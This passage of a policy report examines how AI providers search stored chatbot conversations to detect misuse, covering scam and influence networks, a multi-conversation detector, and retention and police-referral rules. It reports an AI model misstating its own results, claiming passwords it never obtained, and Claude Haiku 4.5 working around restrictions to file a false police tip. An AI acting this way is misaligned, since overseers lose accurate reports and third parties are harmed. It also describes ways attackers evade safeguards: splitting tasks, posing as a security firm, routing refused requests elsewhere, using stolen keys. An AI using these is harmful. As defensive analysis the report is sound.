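An earlier case followed the same order of events. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. OpenAI reportedly examined his account after police named him. Las Vegas police told reporters on 7 January that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

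Some of his questions were about explosives, but he also asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Thousands of people must ask something similar before every Fourth of July. A pattern search in December could not easily have singled him out from that question alone, though a reviewer who saw all his questions together might have been worried.

By the time anyone examined the account, the search could only help explain what had happened. It probably added little, since the police also had notes from his phone in which he described his motives. The chats mainly showed how he had prepared, which a provider can still use to test whether its safeguards would catch the same questions from someone else.

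### Referrals before anyone was hurt

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and he was soon arrested.

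Of the publicly known cases, this one comes closest to a killing prevented by reading someone's conversations. According to Rijo, summarising a Kyrgyz news site's account of a BBC story, the authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the gap is serious, because investigators who see only one side of the conversation can't tell an unprompted threat from one typed in answer to a chatbot's question about the plot of a story.

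The dates also show how little can be learned from the quarterly figure. If the man spent 54 days in custody before 13 August, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter in which OpenAI counted its 200. The case supports the claim that referrals can lead to arrests, but it can't be one of the 200. The alleged conversations ran over two months, and it is unclear whether OpenAI monitored them from early on or found them late and went back through the earlier ones.

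### Scams and influence campaigns

Most of what providers publish about their investigations concerns networks of accounts. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. They included scammers, hackers, covert propagandists, and authoritarian governments trying to control their populations. Retrospective search is better suited to finding these networks than lone attackers, because members of a network return for weeks to do the same work and leave a long record.

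OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such network, which ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot presented as a flirtatious receptionist, and then to human scammers on the messaging app Telegram, who pressured them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produce daily reports on each victim. A few users, probably in Cambodia, asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

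The daily reports listed the victims and estimated how much the scammers could extract from each in a final payment. The police could use records like these to warn people who have not yet realised they are victims. The reports were also OpenAI's main evidence of the damage. The scammers seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and workers in a scam centre may well exaggerate their results to please a supervisor.

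A second network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims. A polite letter about a client's case, translated into American English, contains very few signs of fraud for a searcher to find. Some accounts also made fake membership cards for a bar association, which are far easier to recognise as fraud.

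Others noticed this scam before OpenAI did, and the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms have issued public warnings about it. Such warnings are a good starting point for a lead-based search because they give investigators the names of fake firms and websites to look for. OpenAI's ban could still have helped, provided that the scammers were taking money when they lost their accounts.

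Investigators sometimes identify people by how they write as much as by what they ask for. One small group of accounts drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, although Hong Kong normally uses Traditional characters, and they kept mainland office hours. These clues helped because OpenAI already had other reasons for suspicion, including requests for information about individual Americans and for help with face-swapping software. On their own, the clues are not evidence of wrongdoing, since they would fit many innocent people.

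One account in the report belonged to a person linked to Chinese law enforcement. This user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The status reports described an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, with tactics such as forging documents and filing abusive complaints about dissidents' social media accounts.

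The status reports showed that the campaign had continued despite the refusal and that a much larger operation was behind it. A provider that looked only at the refused request would have counted the refusal as a success. OpenAI then searched public websites and found activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports. This outside check matters because officials also use status reports to make their work look impressive. Banning the account probably did little to hinder the campaign, which could continue with other AI models.

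The influence campaigns often do modest damage. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network that used ChatGPT to write and translate social media posts. Some AI-written posts in OpenAI's case studies drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account mattered more than the use of AI.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar case. Investigators began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered the International Burke Institute, a fake research institute that described itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work, along with a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

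### The espionage campaign against Anthropic's customers' targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which speed mattered more. In mid-September 2025, the company detected suspicious activity and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations worldwide. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded.

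In this case, live monitoring gave Anthropic a starting point, and an investigation using retrospective search then established who was involved and which organisations they had attacked. The hackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company. Someone reading a single task might have believed that claim, but the scale of the activity and the list of targets made it much less plausible.

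Anthropic notified the affected organisations, which is probably the most useful result an investigation like this can have. A company that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and look for whatever the intruders left behind, even if the provider was too late to prevent the break-in.

The investigators could not rely on the transcripts alone, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. A count of break-ins based only on the transcripts would have included some that never happened. The same problem could arise whenever an AI agent does the work, because the log contains the model's own account of what it achieved.

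### Anthropic's search of its own records

A provider faces far fewer obstacles when it examines its own use of a model, because it has no customer's privacy to protect and its staff know what the model was supposed to be doing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is therefore a useful comparison. It describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

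In one incident in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents to be minimal. But the company took about two months to detect and report this one, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

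These were Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so the case is not direct evidence about whether the company should read its users' conversations. It does suggest that stored records are of limited use if nobody examines them soon enough. If a provider can take two months to notice a false murder tip in its own testing, it may well take longer to find something similar in the conversations of millions of users.

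### Harms prevented and harms explained

Searches have had the clearest benefits where the misuse was still going on. A scam that has run for months will probably continue, so finding it late still spares some people. A search done after a mass shooting is too late to save the victims, though it can still give the police evidence and help the provider learn from the case.

| Case | When the provider acted | What this could still prevent |
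|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Eight months before the attack | Possibly the attack, if OpenAI had told the police |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | After the attack | Nothing |
| Las Vegas | After the explosion | Nothing |
| Farmer in Brazil | Before any attack | Possibly a killing, though the man denies guilt |
| Cambodian scams | Probably while victims were still paying | Later losses, unless the scammers switched to other tools |
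| Chinese espionage | After a few successful break-ins | Further break-ins, and more damage from the first ones |
| Campaign against the Japanese prime minister | Apparently after its launch | Very little |

Even the entries in which a provider prevented something are uncertain. OpenAI has observed that the people behind these networks mostly use AI to speed up old methods. A scammer banned from ChatGPT can go back to writing messages by hand or open an account elsewhere. The ban still slows the scammer down and perhaps spares some victims, but nobody has measured either effect.

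### How far to trust the record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the providers, which choose what to publish and have reason to publish investigations that ended well. Cases such as Tumbler Ridge are exceptions, because the harm was so great that they became public anyway. The public record therefore includes very little of the ordinary work that falls between impressive successes and terrible failures.

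Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, complained to Bond that only people who profit from these safety systems examine them. Selective publication could also make searches look less useful than they are. If a referral leads police to a teenager with a gun and a plan to use it, the provider may have to keep quiet to protect the teenager's privacy or a prosecution.

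The published cases rarely distinguish live monitoring from retrospective search. When a company writes that it "identified and banned" a network, a classifier may have caught the first message, or an investigator may have found the accounts weeks later in stored logs. Only a discovery in stored logs would be evidence for keeping conversations. Most of the cases where searching old records clearly helped began with a lead, such as a killer's name or a batch of suspicious posts. None of them clearly began with a pattern search of all users.

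The largest gap in the public record is the number of searches that found nothing. As far as that record shows, the 40 networks OpenAI found could have come from 50 investigations or from 5,000. Fifty would suggest that its staff choose their leads well and seldom read innocent people's conversations. If there were 5,000, staff would have read the chats of a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

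Providers can produce counts when they want to or have to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, along with 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. A provider might reasonably refuse to explain how it finds scammers, because they could use the explanation to avoid detection. It would reveal much less by publishing how many searches it ran, how many people's conversations staff opened, and how many of those people turned out to have done anything wrong.

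## Does a search work when misuse is split across accounts or providers?

Every investigation described so far relied mainly on one company's records. Misuse is harder to investigate when someone spreads it over several conversations, accounts or providers. Of these, several conversations in one account are the easiest case, because the provider already stores them together under one user.

### Several conversations in one account

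In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) found that attempts to get harmful help from nine AI models succeeded 37.4% of the time on average when spread over separate conversations, compared with 18.7% when made in a single request.

Their detector, Magnet, counts what a user has obtained. Experts first list the items a person would need for each kind of harm, which Isak and Dressman call capabilities. For an email scam that steals passwords, the list might include a fake login form and an email template. A language model then reads the AI's answers in each conversation and marks which items they supplied. It doesn't see the user's messages, because a user can invent an innocent reason for a request but still has to obtain the items.

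Each conversation becomes a row of ones and zeros, with one position for each item on the list. Software merges a user's rows by putting a one wherever any of them has a one, so 1001 and 0011 become 1011. Repeated items and weeks of harmless chat don't change the merged row. Magnet flags the user once the merged row contains a set share of the items for any one harm. A reviewer can then see which items the user has and which are missing.

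A provider could keep these rows after deleting the conversations, since they take up little space. But it would then hold a permanent record of possible wrongdoing for everybody, including people who had deleted their chats. The rows also cover only the harms that experts had listed at the time, so the provider would still need the text to search last month's conversations for a newly recognised harm.

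Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. The harmless ones came from the WildChat collection and from failed attacks. They compared Magnet with a detector that judged each conversation alone and with a "compression" detector, which picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together. All three used the same language model as the judge.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were right | Combined score (F1) |
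|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

The share of Magnet's flags that were right can be calculated from its other two scores. Most of the improvement came from looking across conversations, which both of the better detectors did. Magnet led compression by only three percentage points, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. Its advantage was clearer in a separate test on histories full of repeated material, where its recall fell from 73% to 66% while compression's fell from 59% to 43%.

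On the same assumption, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of 168 harmless scenarios (between 3% and 4%). The rate among real users could be lower, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are probably harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary chats. The test covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices, and Magnet can't detect a harm that isn't on the list.

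Magnet's larger limitation here is that it merges conversations by user ID. Isak and Dressman assumed that the attacker would use only one ID, and left misuse spread across several accounts or several companies' models to future work.

### How splitting defeats a count

Suppose a user needs six parts to cause some harm, and a provider raises an alarm once a user has obtained four. A provider that sees all six raises the alarm. If the user gets three parts from one provider and the other three from another, neither raises it, even though the user now has everything. Both would raise it if they lowered the threshold to three, but more innocent users would also reach that threshold.

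To estimate how many more, assume that an innocent user has a 10% chance of having obtained each part for some ordinary reason, independently of the others. The probability of having exactly j of the six parts is C(6, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(6−j), where C(6, j) is the number of ways to choose j parts from six. The share of innocent users flagged is the sum of these probabilities for every j from the alarm level to six.

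| Parts needed for the alarm | All six at one provider | Three at each of two | Two at each of three | Innocent users flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Caught | Missed | Missed | about 1,300 |
| Three | Caught | Caught | Missed | about 16,000 |
| Two | Caught | Caught | Caught | about 114,000 |

Lowering the alarm threshold from four parts to three multiplies the number of innocent people flagged by about 12, and lowering it to two multiplies that number by about seven again. These figures are invented, and they make the detector look more accurate than it would be, because they assume that people obtain each part independently when their interests actually come in clusters. The staff of a print shop, for example, might easily obtain four parts of ticket forgery in a normal week.

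The same arithmetic applies to two accounts at one provider. But if the provider can work out that both accounts belong to the same person, it can merge the two rows and leave the alarm set at four.

### Several accounts at one provider

Misuse split across accounts or providers is difficult to trace, and most research avoids the problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that track a user's requests over time, and it assumes that the provider can follow each user under a stable account or identifier. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens or network addresses, but they did not test any of these. Liao and colleagues' retriever can match requests by purpose without knowing who sent them, but only if the requests are in the same store.

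Investigators have linked accounts in practice. In October 2025, OpenAI described a cluster of accounts with Korean-speaking users, where each account seemed to handle a single technical job. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods, and their work overlapped with a hacking campaign that the security company Trellix had already described. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that one man in Bangladesh had used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. His software sent Claude the same request each time, for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Software can easily match repetition like this, and Anthropic has since built detection based on the operation's habits.

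These are successes, so we can't use them to estimate how many similar groups went unnoticed. A provider can fail to link a second account to someone it has already banned, as happened with Van Rootselaar's second ChatGPT account.

Merging records also fails when several people share one account. Anthropic found that one account was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A detector that merged the account's conversations would combine one customer's chemistry question with another's shopping list and might mistake them for parts of a single plot.

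Misuse is even harder to trace when criminals steal the API keys that businesses use to reach a model, because their activity then appears under the business's name. Anthropic described an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. An investigator who followed those conversations to the account holder would find one of the hacker's victims.

Even when investigators link accounts correctly, they may see a lot of innocent material. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The investigators presumably had to look at those eight accounts to learn that.

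Finding the whole group matters because banning only some of its accounts achieves little. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. The company now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, so it can remove them together.

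### Several providers

A provider normally can't see what a user does with a competitor's model, and often learns about it only because the user mentions it. OpenAI said in its October 2025 report that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use more than one model. A Russian influence operation asked ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers researched how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate their phishing emails. OpenAI could not confirm which video generator the Russian operation used, or whether the hackers went ahead with the automation.

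Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that when an actor uses several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how it uses any one of them (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). A glimpse can still be revealing, as when OpenAI learned from one Chinese official's status report that the campaign against Japan's prime minister had gone ahead.

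Anthropic later described a more deliberate division of labour between providers' models. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with fake people. Claude wrote the fake people's messages, and other companies' models edited their photographs. Those other models also suggested replies for the real people the studio had mixed in with the fake ones. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of the fake people talking to at least 25,000 real people.

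No single conversation in that case revealed the fraud, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. But Anthropic had over two million messages, and the studio's documents showed features designed to get past app stores' reviewers. Splitting the misuse did not protect the studio, because most of the operation still went through one provider.

In May 2026, Claude's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. They had little stored text to search because the platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse, and its users reached Claude through a service with zero data retention (ZDR).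 Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other affected companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

The developer then changed the platform so that more of the biology requests went to other models, which removed the kind of signal that had started the investigation. If a provider has strict safeguards, its records may therefore show less of the most worrying activity over time, even if nobody has stopped. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and the same research could help develop vaccines.

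Outside investigators sometimes see more of an attack than any one provider does. Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies using both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The account came from Gambit Security, which works for neither provider. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links a set of attacks from the spring and summer of 2026 to reports that also describe the use of several models.

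These cases show that people split their misuse between companies, but not how often. No public study seems to have measured how well detection works across real providers. The claim that splitting makes detection much harder rests on experiments within one system, arithmetic like the toy count, and investigators' accounts of what they can't see.

Conversations also sometimes reach a provider the user did not choose. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Engineers building a case system for a Chinese police force thought they were using DeepSeek, but their requests reached an American company's servers. An actor who divides work between two models may therefore have sent both halves to the same provider, though investigators cannot rely on this.

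### Models on the actor's own machine

Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on their own computer. The developer then receives no prompts, so it has no logs to search or to hand over under a court order. Police who seize the computer may find saved conversations, but they need a suspect first.

Brown and colleagues assume that a realistic attacker has a weaker model on their own machine and access to a stronger, better-guarded one online. The stronger model's provider sees only the requests the attacker chooses to send it. Several real actors fit this description. The Chinese official's status reports said that teams in his province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own equipment, although OpenAI could not confirm this. Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to write software for suppressing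 air defences and connected it to a model on an internal network.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on the agency's premises with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, ending Claude's part in the design work, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system itself. Claude's logs could show how the consultant designed the system, including the removal of a check for a warrant, but not whom the agency was watching with it.

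Retrospective search will therefore cover a shrinking share of misuse if capable models keep getting easier to run privately. It still has some value while the strongest models are available only through providers, because people with difficult projects have a reason to return to those providers. The consultant in Mali, for example, needed Claude to build the system but not to run it.

### Sharing signals between providers

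When misuse is split across providers, they can tell each other what they find, most simply by publishing it. In 2025, Anthropic described an influence operation it had shut down. OpenAI recognised the people behind it as those it had banned the year before, in an operation it called A2Z, and credited the detail in Anthropic's report for the match. Publishing also lets outsiders check the claims, but it warns the people under investigation.

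Providers also exchange information directly. Anthropic gave other AI companies details of the dating apps' use of their models. OpenAI wrote that it and Meta had each shared information about scammers that helped the other investigate. Providers usually share indicators, such as website addresses, network addresses and account names, which the other company can look up in its own records without receiving anybody's conversations.

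A more formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about weaknesses in safeguards, threats, and worrying capabilities of their models. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not members. This sharing can help one company fix a weakness that another has discovered, but finding a particular user is a different task. There seem to be no public figures on how often a warning through the Forum has led a member to someone misusing its model.

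Lantern is closer to what a cross-provider search would need. The Tech Coalition, a group of technology companies that fights online child sexual abuse, launched it in November 2023. A participating company uploads a signal, such as an email address, a username or the digital fingerprint of an illegal image. Other companies check it against their own services and decide for themselves what to do. In a trial, the file-storage company Mega shared links it had removed, and Meta used them to find and take down more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

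Lantern can use fingerprints that identify images of child abuse almost perfectly, and those images are illegal wherever they appear. A programme for chatbot misuse would mostly lack this advantage, because the meaning of a question about smoke alarms, for example, depends on who asked it and what else they asked. The Tech Coalition describes Lantern's signals as clues for further investigation, not proof of abuse, and the weaker signals from chatbot conversations would need even more caution.

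None of these arrangements would catch the user in the toy count example, where each provider has seen three parts and neither has raised an alarm, so neither has anything to report. Sharing helps once one company has found something, because the others can then run a lead-based search. To catch this user, the companies would have to pool their tallies for people whom nobody suspects. That would require a joint record of what hundreds of millions of people had asked about, with an identifier to connect each person's accounts.

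Sharing can also spread a mistake. If one company wrongly bans a recruiter, she loses one account, but if it also passes her email address to other providers, she could lose several in a week. The second ban may then look like confirmation of the first. It adds evidence only if the second provider found evidence of misuse in its own records, rather than acting because the first had.

Privacy law limits what companies can share with each other. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a provider needs a lawful basis for sharing personal data and must share no more than the purpose requires. Preventing fraud can qualify as a legitimate interest, but the provider has to weigh it against the user's rights, and the rules are stricter for data about criminal offences. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts companies that carry or store messages for the public from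 disclosing the contents, but generally lets them give other private companies account details, such as a name or network address. The extent to which the Act covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. In both places, sending an indicator is easier to justify than sending a transcript.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle, at least for technical warnings. The American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A 2015 law gave companies further protection, although Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before extending it. These protections apply more clearly to a stolen password or a malicious website than to a customer's disturbing conversation. Rivals would also run a greater risk if they agreed to refuse particular customers, because a court might treat that as a boycott. Lantern's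 rule that each company makes its own decision reduces that risk and gives a wrongly accused user a chance of having the evidence reviewed again.

### Taking a name to every provider

Splitting misuse across accounts or providers should hinder a lead-based search much less than a pattern search, although nobody has measured the difference. A pattern search has to find enough suspicious material in one place to raise an alarm, whereas a lead-based search starts with a reason for suspicion from outside the account. If police have just caught someone with 200 forged tickets, even three questions about ticket printing in that person's account are significant, though they would mean very little in a stranger's. An investigator can also ask a second provider about the same person, and what one provider finds is useful even if the other finds nothing.

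Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources, alongside its own detection tools, among the places where its investigations begin. Anthropic found an account behind a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that researches Russian mercenaries. OpenAI found that someone had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that hackers had reportedly used to send phishing messages. Any provider could look up an address like that in seconds.

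However, the argument depends on the name leading to the right account. The operator of the virus-research platform came back under new identities, and a search for the old ones would have missed the new ones. Someone who uses a reseller or a stolen key may not appear in the provider's customer records at all. A common name also matches many people who have nothing to do with the case. A careful actor who splits activity between providers may well use a different identity at each, which would defeat both kinds of search.

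The request also has to reach each provider before its retention period ends. Asking every provider to search for a name will therefore often find only some of the relevant conversations, though an investigator with a strong lead may not need the rest.

A search can start from an institution rather than a named person. Anthropic recently went through 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it considers adversaries, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. This approach doesn't require all the parts of a project to be in one place, because the institution is the reason for the search. But it puts many scientists under scrutiny because of where they work.

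Sending a suspect's name to every provider also intrudes on his privacy. If the police or another company send the name to five AI providers, four of which he has never used, they have told four more companies that he is a suspect. That may add little harm if he has been arrested and newspapers have already reported it, but it could do real damage to someone who has only been flagged by one company's classifier.

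## What do providers say they keep, read and report?

Even with a suspect's name, an investigator needs the provider to have kept the suspect's conversations and to let its staff open them. The table lists the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, and those that Google applies to developers who use its Gemini models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (developers only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Outside these rules |
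| Business chats | Qualifying customers choose the period | Until deletion or the customer's own time limit | Outside these rules |
| API | 30 days by default | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Flagged content | May keep data from banned accounts to prevent further abuse | Text for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven | No longer period given |
| Model training | May hold de-identified copies that outlast deletion | De-identified copies for up to five years, if the user agrees | No training on abuse logs |
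| Who reads, and when | Trained reviewers, after a flag | A review team, after a flag | Authorised employees, after a flag or repeated suspicious activity |
| When the provider may tell the police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Good-faith belief that sharing is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property | No rule given |
| What the user learns | Perhaps that OpenAI has acted against the account; no promise about referrals | Most government requests; no promise about Anthropic's own reports | Google may email the developer, and offers an appeal after a suspension |

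### How long the text lasts

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a time limit on a consumer chat that the user leaves in their history. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) promised a "30-day data retention period" to users who don't let the company train models on their chats, but according to Anthropic's current help page, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat. If the arson suspect never deleted his January questions, they will still be there in March and probably a year later.

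The 2025 announcement also extended retention to five years for users who allow training. The help page now limits this to de-identified copies. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic also keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Some of the evidence may therefore be preserved if a suspect rated an answer about, for example, alarm systems.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises developers that their data will be deleted automatically within 30 days. But its technical documentation, *API and data retention*, says the company does not retain prompts and answers by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days' retention. Both statements can be true if 30 days is only an upper limit, but an investigator could not tell from them whether a prompt from three weeks ago still exists.

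Anthropic also keeps separate copies of data for some features. If a developer sends Claude a large batch of requests to process together, it stores the batch for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until the developer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the developer set.

Anthropic's compliance service for business customers keeps transcripts from Claude Code and similar apps on employees' computers for six years by default, though the customer can set a different period. OpenAI's equivalent keeps its logs for only 30 days. An employer's compliance team may therefore have a longer record of an employee's Claude Code use than many consumers have in their own accounts.

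The same model can also have different data rules depending on who sells it. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon handles the data under its own retention policy. With Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic handles the data. A search of Anthropic's records for a suspect's name could therefore miss someone who used Claude through Amazon.

Anthropic may keep flagged conversations longer than usual, for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). A search of API data more than a month old will therefore mostly cover conversations that live monitoring has already flagged. OpenAI hopes to make safety checks compatible with ZDR through a system it calls Private Safety Processing.

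One broad exception lets Anthropic keep any chat for as long as necessary "to combat violations of our Usage Policy", whether or not software has flagged it. The company could use this exception to save unflagged chats from a suspect's linked accounts while it investigates. It gives no maximum period for keeping them.

### What remains when a crime comes to light

The age of the messages matters more than the age of the crime. Suppose the arson suspect asked about accelerants on 10 January, the warehouse burned down on 1 March, and police arrested him on 11 March. His message is 60 days old at the time of the arrest, even though the fire was only 10 days earlier.

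| Where he asked on 10 January | What the provider has on 11 March |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude consumer account, chat never deleted | The whole chat |
| The same account, chat deleted on 11 January and never flagged | Probably nothing |
| An app using OpenAI's or Anthropic's API, never flagged | Probably nothing after 9 February |
| An app using Google's API | Probably nothing after 6 March |
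| Claude, with the chat flagged in January | Possibly the whole chat, until January two years later |

A provider that keeps text for 30 days would delete it three weeks before the fire. Google would keep it longer, but would still delete it five days before the arrest. The app's maker may have kept its own copy, in which case the police would do better to ask the maker.

People usually plan a crime over several conversations, so an investigator may find part of the record. If a suspect sent messages at a steady rate up to the day of the crime, the share that survives is (W − D) ÷ L, limited to between zero and one, where W is the retention window in days, D is the number of days between the crime and the search, and L is the number of days spent planning. For an arson planned over 60 days and a search ten days after the fire, a third of the messages survive with a 30-day window and three-quarters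 with a 55-day window. If the search comes 30 days after the fire, none survive with the 30-day window and about 42% survive with the 55-day window.

When a provider keeps messages for only a short time, the surviving ones are always the latest. If someone was planning a fire, they may show when he intended to act, but not who first suggested it or whether he began with an innocent question about insurance. A continuing scam is easier to investigate because the scammers keep adding new messages. A provider that hears about the scam after a year can still read last week's chats.

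These retention periods vary by type of user. Providers keep consumers' chats the longest, including conversations about illnesses and marriages, unless the users delete them. They keep API records for about a month, even if someone is using the API to run a scam.

### Who may read a conversation

OpenAI's reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information and have a duty of confidentiality. Google's reviewers work through an internal platform. They check individual flags, and Google may also send a developer's whole project for manual review if the project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". A single strange prompt should not meet that test, though it might still be flagged.

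For serious violations, Google may close a developer's access to its other services as well as to Gemini. A mistake by Google's reviewers could therefore do unusual harm, for example to a developer who runs a business from a Google account.

All of these descriptions start with suspicious activity the provider has already noticed, and none explains when staff may search conversations that nobody has flagged. Yet providers do make such searches. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account after her name became public, and Anthropic went through a month of activity associated with institutions in countries it considers adversaries. Someone who read only OpenAI's account of its review process could reasonably conclude that staff don't read unflagged chats.

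The rules don't forbid these searches either. Google sets the clearest limit of the three by promising to use its abuse logs only to enforce its policies. But arson would presumably break those policies, so Google could treat a search for the suspect's prompts as enforcement even if the police had asked for it. A stricter rule would state who can approve a search of unflagged conversations, what evidence they need and how far back they can search.

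### When a provider tells the police

OpenAI published its current account of police referrals on 28 April 2026, about eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. After an automated flag, human review and a closer investigation, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

"Imminent" is hard to apply because the user does not have to state a target, a means or a time. If a user gives no date, reviewers have to infer the timing from other signs, such as a recent attempt to buy a gun, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree.

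This threshold is especially hard to apply to old conversations. For example, a pattern search in June might find that a man threatened his former manager in March and has since asked only about unrelated topics. He may have calmed down or taken his plans to another chatbot. The March chat is alarming, but it is weak evidence that anything will happen this week. OpenAI's threshold also concerns future harm, so it is unclear what a reviewer should do with a convincing confession to an old murder.

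The threshold covers harm to other people. OpenAI directs users at risk of harming themselves to crisis services, and in rare cases it notifies the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. The parents receive only the information they need to keep their child safe, not the conversation itself. In April, OpenAI also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to receive such notifications. OpenAI could therefore notify a parent or trusted contact without telling the police.

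Anthropic's privacy policy is worded more loosely than OpenAI's. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), the version in force since 10 September lets the company share personal data with police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent or endanger anyone. A plan to burn down an empty warehouse next winter could qualify, whereas under OpenAI's threshold that would depend on whether the fire might hurt someone.

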